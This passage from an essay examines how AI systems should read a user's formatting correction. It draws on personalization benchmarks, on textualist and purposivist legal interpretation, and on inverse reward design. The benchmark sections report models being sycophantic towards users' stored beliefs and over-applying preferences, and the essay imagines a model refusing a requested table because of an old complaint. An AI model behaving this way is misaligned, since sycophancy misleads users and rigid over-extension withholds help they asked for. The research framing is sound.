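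A similar instruction worked much better in BenchPreS, where models write to officials and other formal recipients on the user's behalf. Yoon and colleagues gave each of ten invented users five style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and paired each user with 39 combinations of recipient and task. With an ordinary prompt, the ten models applied between 38.5% and 86.5% of the preferences they should have left out. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to use only suitable preferences cut its rate from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable ones fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%. The same instruction cut GPT-5.2's rate of applying unsuitable preferences from 41.0% to 21.5%.

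The most likely reason for the difference is that the BenchPreS cases are more obvious. A model that checks whether jokes belong in a letter to the tax office can hardly get the answer wrong. In PairPref, it has to infer what a hiccup or a nearly empty wristband implies. The email correction concerns style, as in BenchPreS, but its hard cases are more like PairPref's, because nothing about a client proposal makes headings clearly right or wrong.

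### Comparing models with people

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human readers. Its benchmark, RPEval, has three labels for how a model should treat a preference when answering: ignore it, let it support the answer alongside more general suggestions, or let it dominate. The middle label is useful because a correction can apply partly. For example, a dislike of bullet points might justify using fewer of them in a long technical guide without banning them.

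When the right label was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time and the four models chose it between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the prompt told the models to judge whether each preference applied. GPT-5 scored 12%. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so most of these models strongly tended to use whatever was in memory. The written answers showed the same tendency, and the models rarely failed to use a suitable preference. Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the evidence for this is weak, since the smallest model had the lowest score, 6%.

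They then tried to fix the problem by having the model reason about how people phrase requests. If $i$ is something the user might intend, $q$ the request and $m$ the stored preferences, their method estimates

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely a user with that intention would be to word the request this way. The second is how plausible the intention is, given the user's preferences. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. Rhythmic music fits their preference, but someone who wanted it would be unlikely to ask for sleep audio, so that intention scores low on the first factor. In practice, a language model ranks the possible intentions on each factor, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank.

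When several preferences were involved, the method handled all of them correctly in 24.0% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best ordinary prompt tested. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it scored 73.4%, but a plain prompt already scored 48.2%. This approach resembles how a careful reader treats an instruction, but it has a weakness with corrections. A user who thinks the assistant has already learned to avoid bullet points has no reason to mention them again, so a next request without formatting instructions is weak evidence either way.

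### Preferences with no bearing on the request

In the pairs that Lu and colleagues wrote, the preference at least concerns the topic, but models also bring up stored information that has nothing to do with the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test items built from long conversations and scores answers for irrelevant personal references, repetition, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Adding a memory system to a model lowered its scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a model with no information about the user can't mention the user's hobbies in an answer. But on questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini fell from 99.9 out of 100 to 38.0 with one memory system.

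The memory systems that summarised users most thoroughly tended to worsen over-personalization the most. With GPT-4o-mini, the MEMOS system scored 77.9 on a separate recall test, compared with 48.7 for simple search, but 41.9 on OP-Bench, compared with 56.0 for simple search. This pattern may not hold for newer models. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used data derived from real social media activity and found that memory systems made over-personalization worse for some models and better for others.

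*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher failure rates across 18 models. The median model let a memory from one area of life distort an answer about another in 53% of cases, and was sycophantic towards the user's stored beliefs in about 97%. The researchers used a search algorithm to find cases that provoke failures, and counted a case as failed if any one of three attempts went wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often users meet the problem.

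PersistBench gives better evidence on whether the two errors have to trade off. It includes 100 cases where the model should use a memory, and failure rates on these ranged from 2% to 59%. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both errors. It wrongly carried memories from one area of life into another in 18% of cases and missed useful memories in 2%. GPT-4o carried memories across in only 13% of cases but missed useful ones in 53%. Across models, the two kinds of failure were only weakly related. This is more encouraging than the trade-off in BenchPreS and gives some reason to hope that a model can get better at both.

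Filtering memories by their similarity to the request reduces leakage but increases missed use. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0 to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but missed use rose from 20% to 97%. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all the memories and sorted them under headings such as health, employment and finance. When the sorting model could add headings, leakage fell by 8.8 points on average, missed use fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%, and sycophancy barely changed.

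Headings are easy to add, and they worked best when a memory clearly belonged to one area of life, which a complaint about formatting often doesn't. If the system files the complaint under employment, the model probably won't apply it to recipes, but under a general heading like "writing style" it would have no such hint. No heading of this kind distinguishes a client email from a client proposal.

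### Preferences that models forget

Models also make the opposite mistake and ignore a preference the user stated earlier. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated conversation between a preference and a request it applied to. For instance, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a generic answer would include jazz clubs. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time.

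These models date from 2024, and current ones handle long conversations much better, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The causes of the failures are still worth knowing. On questions about restaurants for travellers, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% after ten turns. The model could evidently still find the preference but didn't use it without the reminder. After 300 turns the reminder no longer helped Gemini, which scored 5%, but it raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 14% to 98%.

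Yoon and colleagues found a milder version of this in newer models. All ten could list all of the user's preferences when asked, but they applied only 50% to 89% of the ones that suited the letter they were writing. So a model can under-extend a correction because it fails to act on it, as well as because it fails to retrieve it. Failure to retrieve was the main problem with the search-based memories that Li and colleagues tested.

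A reminder makes all the user's preferences more prominent, including those that don't fit the situation. Zhao and colleagues couldn't have detected this drawback, since their test contains no cases where the model should set a preference aside. The results from PairPref and RPEval suggest that the drawback would be serious.

### From stored preferences to corrections

Of these benchmarks, *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing corrections. It contains 756 histories in which a simulated user keeps objecting to a model's drafts until they are right. In one, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods in work with Dr. Chen and computational ones in work with Dr. Park. The researcher then makes a new request that mentions one of the two colleagues, and the model has to infer from the earlier objections what the researcher will want.

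None of the ten models did well. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65% of what the user wanted, and 49% of what it inferred was correct. When the researchers supplied only the conversations from the right context, these figures rose to 85% and 70%. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from applying a preference that belonged to another context. Seven of the ten models scored above 9 out of 10 when the researchers told them the correct preference, so following preferences wasn't the main difficulty. Newer models would probably do better, but the errors resemble those in PairPref.

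CUPID fixes the scope of each objection in advance. A complaint about a paper with Dr. Chen applies to all work with Dr. Chen, and each new request names the relevant person or thing. In the email example, this would be like stating that the correction covers everything for this client, which is only one of the five possible readings.

Real corrections could be easier or harder for models to handle than stored preferences. A correction comes with the draft that provoked it, which could help the model see what the complaint covers, though some of the agents that Liang and colleagues tested over-extended even with the full transcript. But a correction is usually a direct order about something visible on the page, and Yoon and colleagues found that emojis and nicknames were among the hardest preferences for models to hold back. They suspect that models treat these preferences as simple instructions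 about expression, and "no bullet points" looks like the same kind of instruction.

Yoon and colleagues kept only cases in which three annotators, all co-authors, agreed about whether a preference applied. This removed 5.7% of the candidate preferences. Their example of a removed case is a distinctive formatting style in formal writing, which some annotators found helpful and others inappropriate. Whether the email correction should cover a client proposal is the same kind of question, so even a perfect score on BenchPreS wouldn't show that a model can answer it.

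## Reading a correction by its words

A model that can't tell whether the email correction covers a client proposal can at least start with the user's words. Textualists treat the words of a rule as the main evidence of what it covers, but they don't ask readers to take them literally. A literal reading of "No bullet points, headings or other formatting" would ban the numbered steps in a recipe, and a textualist can reject that reading.

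### What a reasonable reader would understand

Antonin Scalia, then a Supreme Court justice, gave the best-known defence of textualism in *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System* (1995). He argued that judges should ask what a statute's words mean and should not look for intentions that the legislature never expressed. But he also called strict readings a "degraded form of textualism", and wanted judges to read a text "reasonably, to contain all that it fairly means". John Manning, a law professor and another leading textualist quoted by Brannon, asks how a "reasonable user of words" would have understood the text. Such a reader knows the context and knows that people leave a lot unsaid.

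The 1993 case *Smith v. United States* shows how far reading a text by its words can be from reading it literally. Smith had tried to trade an unloaded gun for cocaine. A federal statute lengthened the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm during and in relation to a drug crime, and six of the nine justices held that Smith had done so. They pointed out that dictionaries define "use" very broadly and that the statute does not contain the words "as a weapon". The next subsection, on confiscating guns, also refers to guns "used in" crimes such as illegal sales, where the gun is only merchandise.

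Scalia dissented. He argued that the meaning of a word as elastic as "use" depends on its context, and that people who talk about using a gun ordinarily mean using it as a weapon. The words "as a weapon" were therefore "reasonably implicit". In the lectures, he compared this to asking someone "Do you use a cane?" The questioner wants to know whether the person walks with a cane, not whether a grandfather's antique cane hangs in the hallway.

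"Formatting" can be read broadly or narrowly in the same way. If a colleague asked whether you had used any formatting in an email, you wouldn't mention the paragraph breaks, even though they are formatting in the broad sense. A model that reads as Scalia did can keep the paragraphs without having to guess why the user complained.

Scalia's dissent also requires a reader to choose among the meanings a phrase already has, rather than invent one to fit the case. The majority had said that it was counting only use as a weapon or for trade, not every possible use of a gun. Scalia replied that "uses a firearm" has a broad sense and an ordinary narrow one, but that in English it never means "uses as a weapon or for trade". By the same argument, "formatting" might or might not include bold type, but it can't mean "bullet points, headings and cheerful opening lines".

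Even simple orders depend on this kind of reading. In the 1830s the jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". The servant understands that the money is for the meat, that the usual butcher will do, that the meat should be the kind this household puts in soup, and that any change goes back to the housekeeper. None of this is in the order. Lieber added that spelling it all out wouldn't have helped, because each extra instruction would have needed interpreting too. So asking users to write more careful corrections can help only up to a point. The servant also knows the household, whereas an assistant in a first conversation with a user hasn't yet learned that user's habits.

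### The unspoken limit on "no"

The hardest word to interpret in the email correction is probably "no". "No bullet points" contains a quantifier, a word like "all", "any" or "no" that makes a claim about everything of some kind, but people almost never mean everything. If someone says that everybody went to Paris, listeners assume "everybody" refers to a group they and the speaker know, such as the family. Linguists call this quantifier domain restriction, meaning that the context implicitly limits what the quantifier covers. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), cite a related example from the philosopher Kent Bach, in which a mother tells a child who is crying over a small cut, "You are not going to die." She means that the child won't die from this cut.

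The limit is easy to write down. Let $t$ stand for any text the model might write for the user, and let $B(t)$ mean that the text contains bullet points. Then "no bullet points" means

$$\forall t\,\big(t \in C \rightarrow \neg B(t)\big)$$

or, in words, every text in the set $C$ is free of bullet points. The user's words supply $B$, and the listener has to supply $C$. The five readings of the email correction are five choices of $C$, so choosing $C$ amounts to choosing the correction's reach. Each wider set contains the narrower ones, so a model that follows a wide reading also satisfies every narrower one. That makes the wide reading look safe, but only if nobody minds losing the bullet points in the other texts.

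Tobia and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers supply such a limit when they read rules. They recruited 4,500 people in the United States, using quotas to match the population, and analysed responses from the 4,430 who passed basic checks. Each person read fragments of rules and chose what each one meant. One group read laws, another read a company's rules (mostly for its employees), and a third read rules with made-up words in place of many ordinary ones.

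One company rule mentioned "any administrative assistant". People could take this to mean all or some administrative assistants, either in the world or in the company. Most chose all of those in the company. The legal version mentioned "any law enforcement officer", and most people limited it to officers in the country that passed the law. The researchers counted every answer except "all, anywhere in the world" as a restriction. For the two versions together, they estimated that 84.9% of readers restricted "any" (95% confidence interval 78.4% to 90.0%).

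That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone answering at random would pick one of the three restricted answers 75% of the time. Most people chose the same restricted answer, which is stronger evidence. The estimate also rests on far fewer than 4,500 people, because the main analysis used only the first question each person answered, to keep one question from influencing the next. That left just under 70 people per question in the legal version. A second sample of 122 law students, who had not yet studied legislation, also restricted the word.

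American judges tend to do the opposite. In a 1997 case, the Supreme Court held that "any other term of imprisonment" included sentences from state courts, because "any" naturally has an "expansive meaning". In 2005 it limited "convicted in any court" to American courts, but based this on a presumption that Congress legislates for the United States, not on how people ordinarily use "any". On this point, a model that copied textualist judges would over-extend corrections more than one that followed the textualists' own theory about ordinary readers.

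The experiment still doesn't show where a reader would draw the line for the email correction. The only boundary in its possible answers was the company, and a company's rules obviously apply within the company. Similarly, nobody disputes that a correction covers what the model writes for this user and not for other people. Someone could cheaply run the same experiment on corrections, with the five readings as the possible answers.

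### Readers who don't take rules literally

Tobia and colleagues concluded that people read rules with an "intuitive anti-literalism". It can broaden a rule as well as narrow it. When a rule banned setting off "rockets", an estimated 85.3% of readers thought it also banned setting off just one. When it banned setting off "a rocket", 76.6% thought it covered one or more. About 82% took "whoever files his form" and a similar company rule to include people of any gender. The user in the running example wrote "headings", although the draft had only one. A model that read this literally could keep a single heading in the next version and claim to have obeyed, but few people would accept that.

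Some of the literal answers may have come from people who weren't paying much attention. In an exploratory analysis, participants who spent longer on the survey or felt more confident gave slightly more of the answers that the legal canons predict, many of which are non-literal. The researchers advise caution about this result, and the effect of time was small.

They also describe a 2020 study of the old puzzle about vehicles in the park. Most people who were asked whether a bicycle is a vehicle said yes. But most people in a second group, who read a rule banning vehicles from the park, thought it allowed bicycles. A third group read an arbitrary rule that only vehicles could display a blue sticker, and judged what counts as a vehicle much as the first group had. So appearing in a rule isn't enough to narrow the word's meaning. The park seems to have made the difference, probably because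 readers guessed why someone would want to keep vehicles out of it.

This causes some trouble for textualism. If ordinary readers consider a rule's likely purpose when they work out what its words mean, then a judge who follows ordinary meaning has to consider it too. In practice, many textualists rely on dictionaries, which don't explain why anyone would ban vehicles from a park. For a model reading corrections, the words and the purpose are therefore harder to separate than the names of the two schools suggest.

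### What the words rule out

Non-literal readings also have limits. Scalia insisted that words have a limited range of meaning and that no interpretation may go beyond it. His favourite example in the lectures was the constitutional rule that the government may not take life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Courts have used this rule to protect certain liberties whatever procedure is followed, but Scalia thought it guaranteed only a proper procedure.

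This gives a useful check on what a model may claim a user's correction asked for. "No bullet points, headings or other formatting" can't mean shorter emails, fewer exclamation marks or a warmer tone. If an assistant saves the note "User prefers a casual style", a second model that compares the note with the correction should reject it. Liang and colleagues found many overbroad notes, so a check like this would often be needed.

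However, it would miss many of the worst notes. "User dislikes formatting" stays within the range of the user's words and could still ruin a recipe. The words limit fairly well which features of the output the correction covers, but they hardly limit which texts it applies to, because that depends on the unspoken $C$.

Even the limit on features is less firm than it seems, because the user also wrote "It looks like a machine wrote it." A strict reader would say that this sentence only explains the order given in the first, but many reasonable readers would take it as a hint to fix whatever else looks mechanical.

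Scalia allowed one exception to following the text, for obvious slips, as when a statute has "defendant" where only "plaintiff" makes sense. He did not extend it to rules that a legislature had written too broadly. Users make slips too, and models handle typing errors well, but users more often write too broadly, as when they write "no formatting" and mean "not like this". Textualists handle overbreadth by asking what the words convey in context, which a model can do only if it still has the context.

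### Asking a second reader

A practical advantage of asking what a correction's words mean, as a textualist does, is that someone else can check the answer. If one model interprets "formatting" as excluding paragraph breaks, a second model can check that interpretation against the same correction and draft. It would have much less evidence for checking a claim about what the user privately wanted.

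Agreement between models wouldn't prove much, because models share habits. All eight models that Lu and colleagues tested over-applied preferences in their written answers, so any two of them could easily agree on too broad a reading. Disagreement is more useful because it suggests the words leave the matter open. Human experts also disagree about ordinary meaning. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 case on whether a ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender employees, the majority and both dissents appealed to ordinary meaning but reached opposite conclusions.

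All of this assumes that a language model is a sound judge of what words ordinarily mean. Some judges think it can at least help. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted chatbots in two cases. One concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and the other whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom argued that because these models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, they may reflect how people use a phrase, even one that no dictionary defines. In the second case he put the same question to three chatbots ten times each. The answers varied in their details but had a common core, much as one would expect from a group of people. Newsom proposed using chatbots to supplement dictionaries and other tools.

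*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. The training data isn't a natural sample of how people use language, companies don't optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary usage, and a chatbot can't reliably summarise the text it learned from. The paper also shows that very small changes to a prompt, which a judge might make without noticing, can reverse the answer. Newsom's repeated questions don't address this, because asking the same question ten times measures how much the answers vary by chance, not how much they depend on the wording.

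The objection applies only partly to corrections. A judge can consult a dictionary instead of a chatbot, but an assistant has to interpret the correction before it can write the next email. The assistant also doesn't need to produce a definition, and understanding a sentence in a conversation may be easier for a model than describing how people in general use a word. So the objection applies most directly to systems that ask a model explicit questions, such as "Does 'formatting' include headings in a proposal?"

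Such a system could ask in more than one way, for example whether the correction bans headings in the proposal and, separately, whether the proposal may have headings. If the answers contradict each other, it should treat the correction as ambiguous. Waldon and colleagues recommend using several models and prompts for any such legal use. They also think judges could use a model as a "dialectical partner" to look for arguments the judges have overlooked. An assistant could likewise set out the best case for a narrow reading and for a broad one before choosing. This seems more promising than asking a direct question, but the assistant still has to choose between the readings.

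### A sentence typed in seconds

Textualism suits corrections worst when it draws conclusions from an author's exact phrasing. In *Smith*, both sides compared "uses" with the language around it. The majority relied on the subsection about confiscation, and Scalia relied on the fact that the statute punishes anyone who "uses or carries" a gun. Brannon describes a related presumption that every word in a statute has some effect, because Congress chooses its words meaningfully. Reading this closely can lead to very fine distinctions. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that someone who accepts a gun as payment for drugs does not "use" it, although under *Smith* the person who pays with the gun does.

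A user's correction can't support that kind of analysis. The user mentioned bullet points and headings because they were on the screen. If the draft had no table, the user didn't decide to leave tables off the list, and they probably didn't weigh "formatting" against "styling" either. A model shouldn't infer anything from these details.

Much of the correction's meaning also depends on the draft. "It" in the second sentence refers to one particular email, and "formatting" is the user's name for what had gone wrong there. Textualists accept this sort of context, since a reasonable reader of the conversation would have seen the draft. But an assistant's memory may keep the correction without the draft. In the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, when a rule used a made-up word, as in "any volips", and readers had almost nothing else to go on, more of them chose the unlimited reading, the reverse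 of the result for administrative assistants. An assistant might likewise read a stored correction as unlimited, though the comparison is loose because the correction contains real words. This is still a reason to store a description of the draft with the correction, such as "said about a short email to a client, which had a heading and a bulleted list". The description would probably help only somewhat, given what Liang and colleagues found with full transcripts.

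It is also unclear whether a correction is a rule. Tobia and colleagues argue that people read words differently inside rules. For example, "his" covers everyone in "whoever files his form" but refers to one man in "His car is over there". "No bullet points" is phrased like a posted rule, which invites a general reading, while "It looks like a machine wrote it" is a remark about a single draft. A reader who takes the correction as a rule will apply it to the proposal too, but one who takes it as a complaint about the email may not. The user's wording supports both readings. The choice between them depends on what the user was trying to achieve by removing the formatting, and the only direct evidence of that is the remark that the email looked machine-written.

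## Reading a correction by its purpose

A purposivist would start from the user's complaint about the draft, "It looks like a machine wrote it." On this view, the ban on formatting is meant to fix that problem, so the model should apply it wherever it would keep the text from looking machine-written.

### The mischief rule

The classic statement of this method comes from *Heydon's Case*, an English decision of 1584. It lists four things for judges to consider: the law before the statute, the "mischief and defect" the old law failed to address, the remedy Parliament chose, and the true reason for the remedy. Judges should then prefer the reading that suppresses the mischief and advances the remedy. Lawyers call this the mischief rule.

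*The Mischief Rule* (Bray 2021) illustrates reading a rule by its purpose with a Tennessee statute that required railway engineers to do everything possible to stop the train if an animal was on the track. The statute clearly covered cows, but in 1902 a court had to decide whether it also covered three geese. No dictionary defines "animal" to include cows but exclude small creatures. The court said that if geese counted, trains would also have to stop for frogs and fishing worms. It found that the statute mainly addressed derailments, and held that it didn't cover the geese.

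For the email correction, the four answers might be:

1. Before the correction, the model could format the user's emails in any way.
2. The fault was that a short email to a client looked machine-written.
3. The remedy was to remove the formatting.
4. The reason was that people seldom put headings in a short email, so plain paragraphs look more like a person's work.

The wording of the correction left unclear which texts "no bullet points" applies to. The second answer suggests that it applies only to texts that would embarrass the user if they looked machine-written, which doesn't include a recipe the user asked for at home.

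Bray calls this the rule's stopping-point function, because it gives a reader a reason to stop at one reading instead of a wider one. The rule's second, rarer function is to block clever evasions. A model could evade the email correction by replacing each bullet with a dash and each heading with a line in capitals. Dashes arguably aren't bullet points, but the email would look just as mechanical as before.

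### When the words are clear and the purpose disagrees

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about whether readers need a rule's purpose even when its words are clear. Their example was a ban on vehicles in a park. Hart thought that "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning that includes ordinary cars, so an official can apply the ban to a car without asking its purpose. He agreed that judges should consider social aims in doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Fuller replied with the example of a World War II truck mounted on a pedestal. The truck is in perfect working order and is as much a vehicle as any car, yet hardly anyone would decide whether the ban covers it without asking what the ban is for. Fuller thought people also rely on the rule's purpose for an ordinary car, which seems easier only because its danger to people in the park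 is so obvious.

If the client replies by asking for a numbered list, that list is the email correction's counterpart to the truck. It is formatting on any definition, but a client who has just asked for it is unlikely to find it suspicious.

In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court took Fuller's side of this argument very far. It held that a ban on bringing foreigners into the country under contract to work did not apply to a church that had hired an English minister. The Court accepted that the hiring fell within the letter of the law but decided the case by the law's spirit. Modern purposivists generally agree that clear words should govern. Under the absurdity doctrine, courts can still depart from clear words when following them would produce a result no reasonable legislature could have wanted.

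For corrections, the absurdity doctrine handles only extreme cases, such as a model refusing a user's direct request for a table because of an old complaint about bullet points. Writing a client proposal without headings would be a little unhelpful but not absurd, so the doctrine doesn't decide that case.

The correction's purpose is more useful for handling the table. The user's request for one would override the correction anyway, because it is newer and more specific. But the model must also decide how to format the rest of the email and whether the user still objects to formatting. If the aim was to avoid looking machine-written, the text around the table should stay plain, and the correction still applies to the next email. The user might also ask for a comparison of five suppliers on price, delivery time and warranty without mentioning a table. Many people would make a table by hand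 for that, so the purpose gives the model a reason to use one too.

Purpose can also widen a correction, so that a model leaves out stock phrases like "I hope this finds you well". Bray's version of the mischief rule might not go this far, since it widens a text only modestly and mainly to stop evasions. The list of machine-like features also has no obvious end. It could include tidy three-part sentences, relentless politeness and perfect spelling, and a model that took the aim far enough would add typos. A sensible compromise is to drop the stock phrase without recording that the user banned it.

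### How broadly to state the aim

The best-known modern account of purposivism is in Henry Hart (a different Hart) and Albert Sacks's 1958 teaching materials, *The Legal Process*. As Bray describes it, a court should put itself in the legislature's position and assume that the legislators were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". The court compares the new law with the old one to find the mischief. It then infers a general purpose from cases that the statute undoubtedly covers and reasons by analogy to the disputed case.

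Bray argues that reading a rule by its general purpose is a different method from reading it by the mischief it addressed. We use "reason" for both what prompts people to act and what they aim to achieve. The mischief is the past problem that prompted the rule, so others can check it. The purpose is a future aim, which a reader can state more or less abstractly.

Here the user's remark is less helpful than it first seems. It says what prompted the correction, but it is compatible with several aims:

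| Possible aim | Email to a colleague | Proposal for the client | Stock opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| This client dislikes emails that look machine-written | Formatting allowed | Headings allowed | Avoid with this client |
| No client should suspect that a machine writes the user's messages | Formatting allowed | Headings allowed if people normally use them in proposals | Avoid with all clients |
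| Everything the user sends should sound like the user | Plain text | Headings allowed if the user normally uses them | Avoid everywhere |

All three aims leave the recipe alone, so purpose rules out the widest of the five readings of the correction. The third aim covers the most texts but still allows headings in a proposal if this user would have written them, so a broader aim doesn't necessarily mean a broader ban on formatting. A model that decided only how widely to apply "no formatting" would miss this.

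However, the method doesn't determine which row to use. Courts have the same difficulty. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had undersized fish thrown overboard to avoid prosecution. He was charged with destroying a "tangible object" under a law that Congress passed after several large accounting scandals. The fish would count if the law's aim was to stop people from destroying evidence, but not if it was to stop companies from hiding fraud. The Supreme Court ruled that they didn't count, and Justice Ginsburg's opinion referred repeatedly to the accounting scandals.

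Justice Scalia resisted this kind of narrowing. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), he wrote that prohibitions often go beyond the main evil to cover "reasonably comparable evils". Bray replies that this is a reason not to treat the mischief as the limit in every case, but not a reason to ignore it. For corrections, Scalia's phrase is a fairly good guide to the easier cases. An equally stiff email to a different client is a comparable evil, and someone who complained about the first would probably complain about the second. The phrase helps less with the proposal, because the model would need to know the correction's aim before it could judge what is comparable.

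Lawyers also disagree about what a purpose is. Almeida, Knobe and colleagues distinguish three answers in *Purposes in law and in life*: what the rule's author originally intended, the goal that shows the rule in its best light, and the goal that the rule serves in current practice. In four experiments with lawyers and other people, participants mostly went by current practice, for laws as well as for physical objects. A correction's purpose might also change with use. Suppose a user complains about one email, then spends six months approving both plain emails and proposals with headings. By then the correction works as a rule about the user's emails, whatever the user first intended. This suggests that a model should revise its account of a correction's purpose as evidence comes in, though the experiments didn't involve one person's instructions to an assistant.

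Because the aim is so open, readers can also favour the version that suits them. In two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, Katz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, found that sympathy for one side influenced people less when they were told to follow a law's plain meaning than when they were told to follow the legislature's intention or policy considerations. Sympathy may be less of a problem for models. *Silicon Formalism* reports that language models, given a case earlier given to judges and law students, tended to follow the law and disregard nonlegal factors, as the students did. But a model that habitually adds headings might still read the aim of a correction about them narrowly, since that would let it keep adding them.

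### Manning's objection

Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, objects that purposivism undoes political compromises. Legislators who disagree often settle on a rule that stops at an awkward point because some of them would go no further. If judges then extend the rule to fit its overall purpose, legislators cannot reliably limit what they agree to. Manning therefore wants judges to give priority to evidence about how a reasonable person uses words over evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems.

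Purposivists reply that they too can ask what a reasonable person would have meant, so their method needn't depend on guessing what hundreds of legislators were thinking. According to The Dispatch, an American magazine, they also tend to see textualists as wilfully blind to what the legislature wanted, a blindness that forces it to "idiot-proof" its laws.

The purposivists have the stronger argument about corrections. The user with the client email didn't bargain with anyone over the word "formatting", so there is no compromise to protect. It is also much less reasonable to demand foolproof drafting from someone typing a complaint than from a legislature. Manning's distinction still matters, though, because a model that asks how a reasonable person would solve the problem of machine-looking emails may come up with many stylistic changes, when the user asked for plain text and might be satisfied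 with that.

### A formal version

Robotics researchers have developed a mathematical method that resembles the mischief rule. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. The engineer expects only dirt paths and grass, so the formula rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. If it treats the formula as a complete statement of what the engineer wants, it may drive into the lava.

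The researchers propose that the robot should treat the formula as evidence about what the engineer wants, given the setting the engineer had in mind. They assume that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the stated objective, $w^*$ is the true one, and $\tilde M$ is the setting the author had in mind. The variable $\xi$ is a course of action, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as how much grass it crosses. The probability that an agent pursuing the stated objective in that setting would take course $\xi$ is $\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$, so the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average true value of what the agent would do. The constant $\beta$ measures how good the author is at choosing objectives. In words, people tend to state objectives that would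 work well, by their own true standards, in the situation they are thinking about.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to the true objective:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

The last factor is how plausible each true objective was before the author wrote anything.

To apply this to corrections, consider an invented example in which the user wants plain text either in emails only (the narrow aim) or in everything (the broad aim). Before the correction, the model assigns a probability of 70% to the narrow aim and 30% to the broad one. The user could say either "No formatting" or "No formatting in emails". Each document that comes out as the user wants scores 1 point, and $\beta = 2$.

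First suppose the user is thinking only about an email. Either sentence produces a plain email, which is worth 1 point under both aims. The user therefore says each sentence with probability one half whichever aim they have, so hearing "No formatting" leaves the probability of the broad aim at 30%.

Now suppose the user is looking at an email and a proposal, both with headings. "No formatting" makes both documents plain, which is worth 1 point under the narrow aim and 2 under the broad one. "No formatting in emails" is worth 2 and 1. The probability that the user says "No formatting" is then

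$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{4}} \approx 0.12 \quad\text{(narrow aim)}, \qquad \frac{e^{4}}{e^{2}+e^{4}} \approx 0.88 \quad\text{(broad aim)}$$

and the probability of the broad aim rises to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.88}{0.3\times 0.88+0.7\times 0.12} \approx 0.76$$

"No formatting" is strong evidence of a broad aim in the second case but no evidence of one in the first. This is another reason to store a description of the draft with the correction, since a model given only those two words can't distinguish the two cases.

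The calculation also shows the method's main limitation. When the user was looking only at an email, the answer came entirely from the model's starting probabilities of 70% and 30%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work well unless the starting probabilities give some weight to roughly the right objective. The method therefore doesn't settle how broadly to state the aim, because someone must still choose which aims to list and how likely each one is.

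### Acting on an uncertain aim

Once the model has probabilities for the different aims, it still has to decide what to write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their simulated robot choose the route that did best under the worst plausible objective. On maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot generally avoided the lava, while one that took the formula literally entered it more often. But a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

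For corrections, this sort of caution can favour either answer, depending on which option is treated as the default and scored as zero. Suppose headings would make a proposal 1 point better than plain text under the narrow aim and 2 points worse under the broad one. If plain text is the default, the worst case for headings is −2, so a cautious model leaves them out. If headings are the default, plain text scores −1 under the narrow aim and +2 under the broad one, so a cautious model keeps the headings to avoid the possible loss of 1 point.

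Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several defaults. The robot's average behaviour in the original setting worked best in their tests, they think because the new maps resembled the old ones. For the email correction, the corresponding default would be plain text everywhere, which is reasonable for another email but bad for a recipe.

Later work has made the method more flexible. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the possible true objectives to take any form, as long as the system can assign and update their probabilities. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain.

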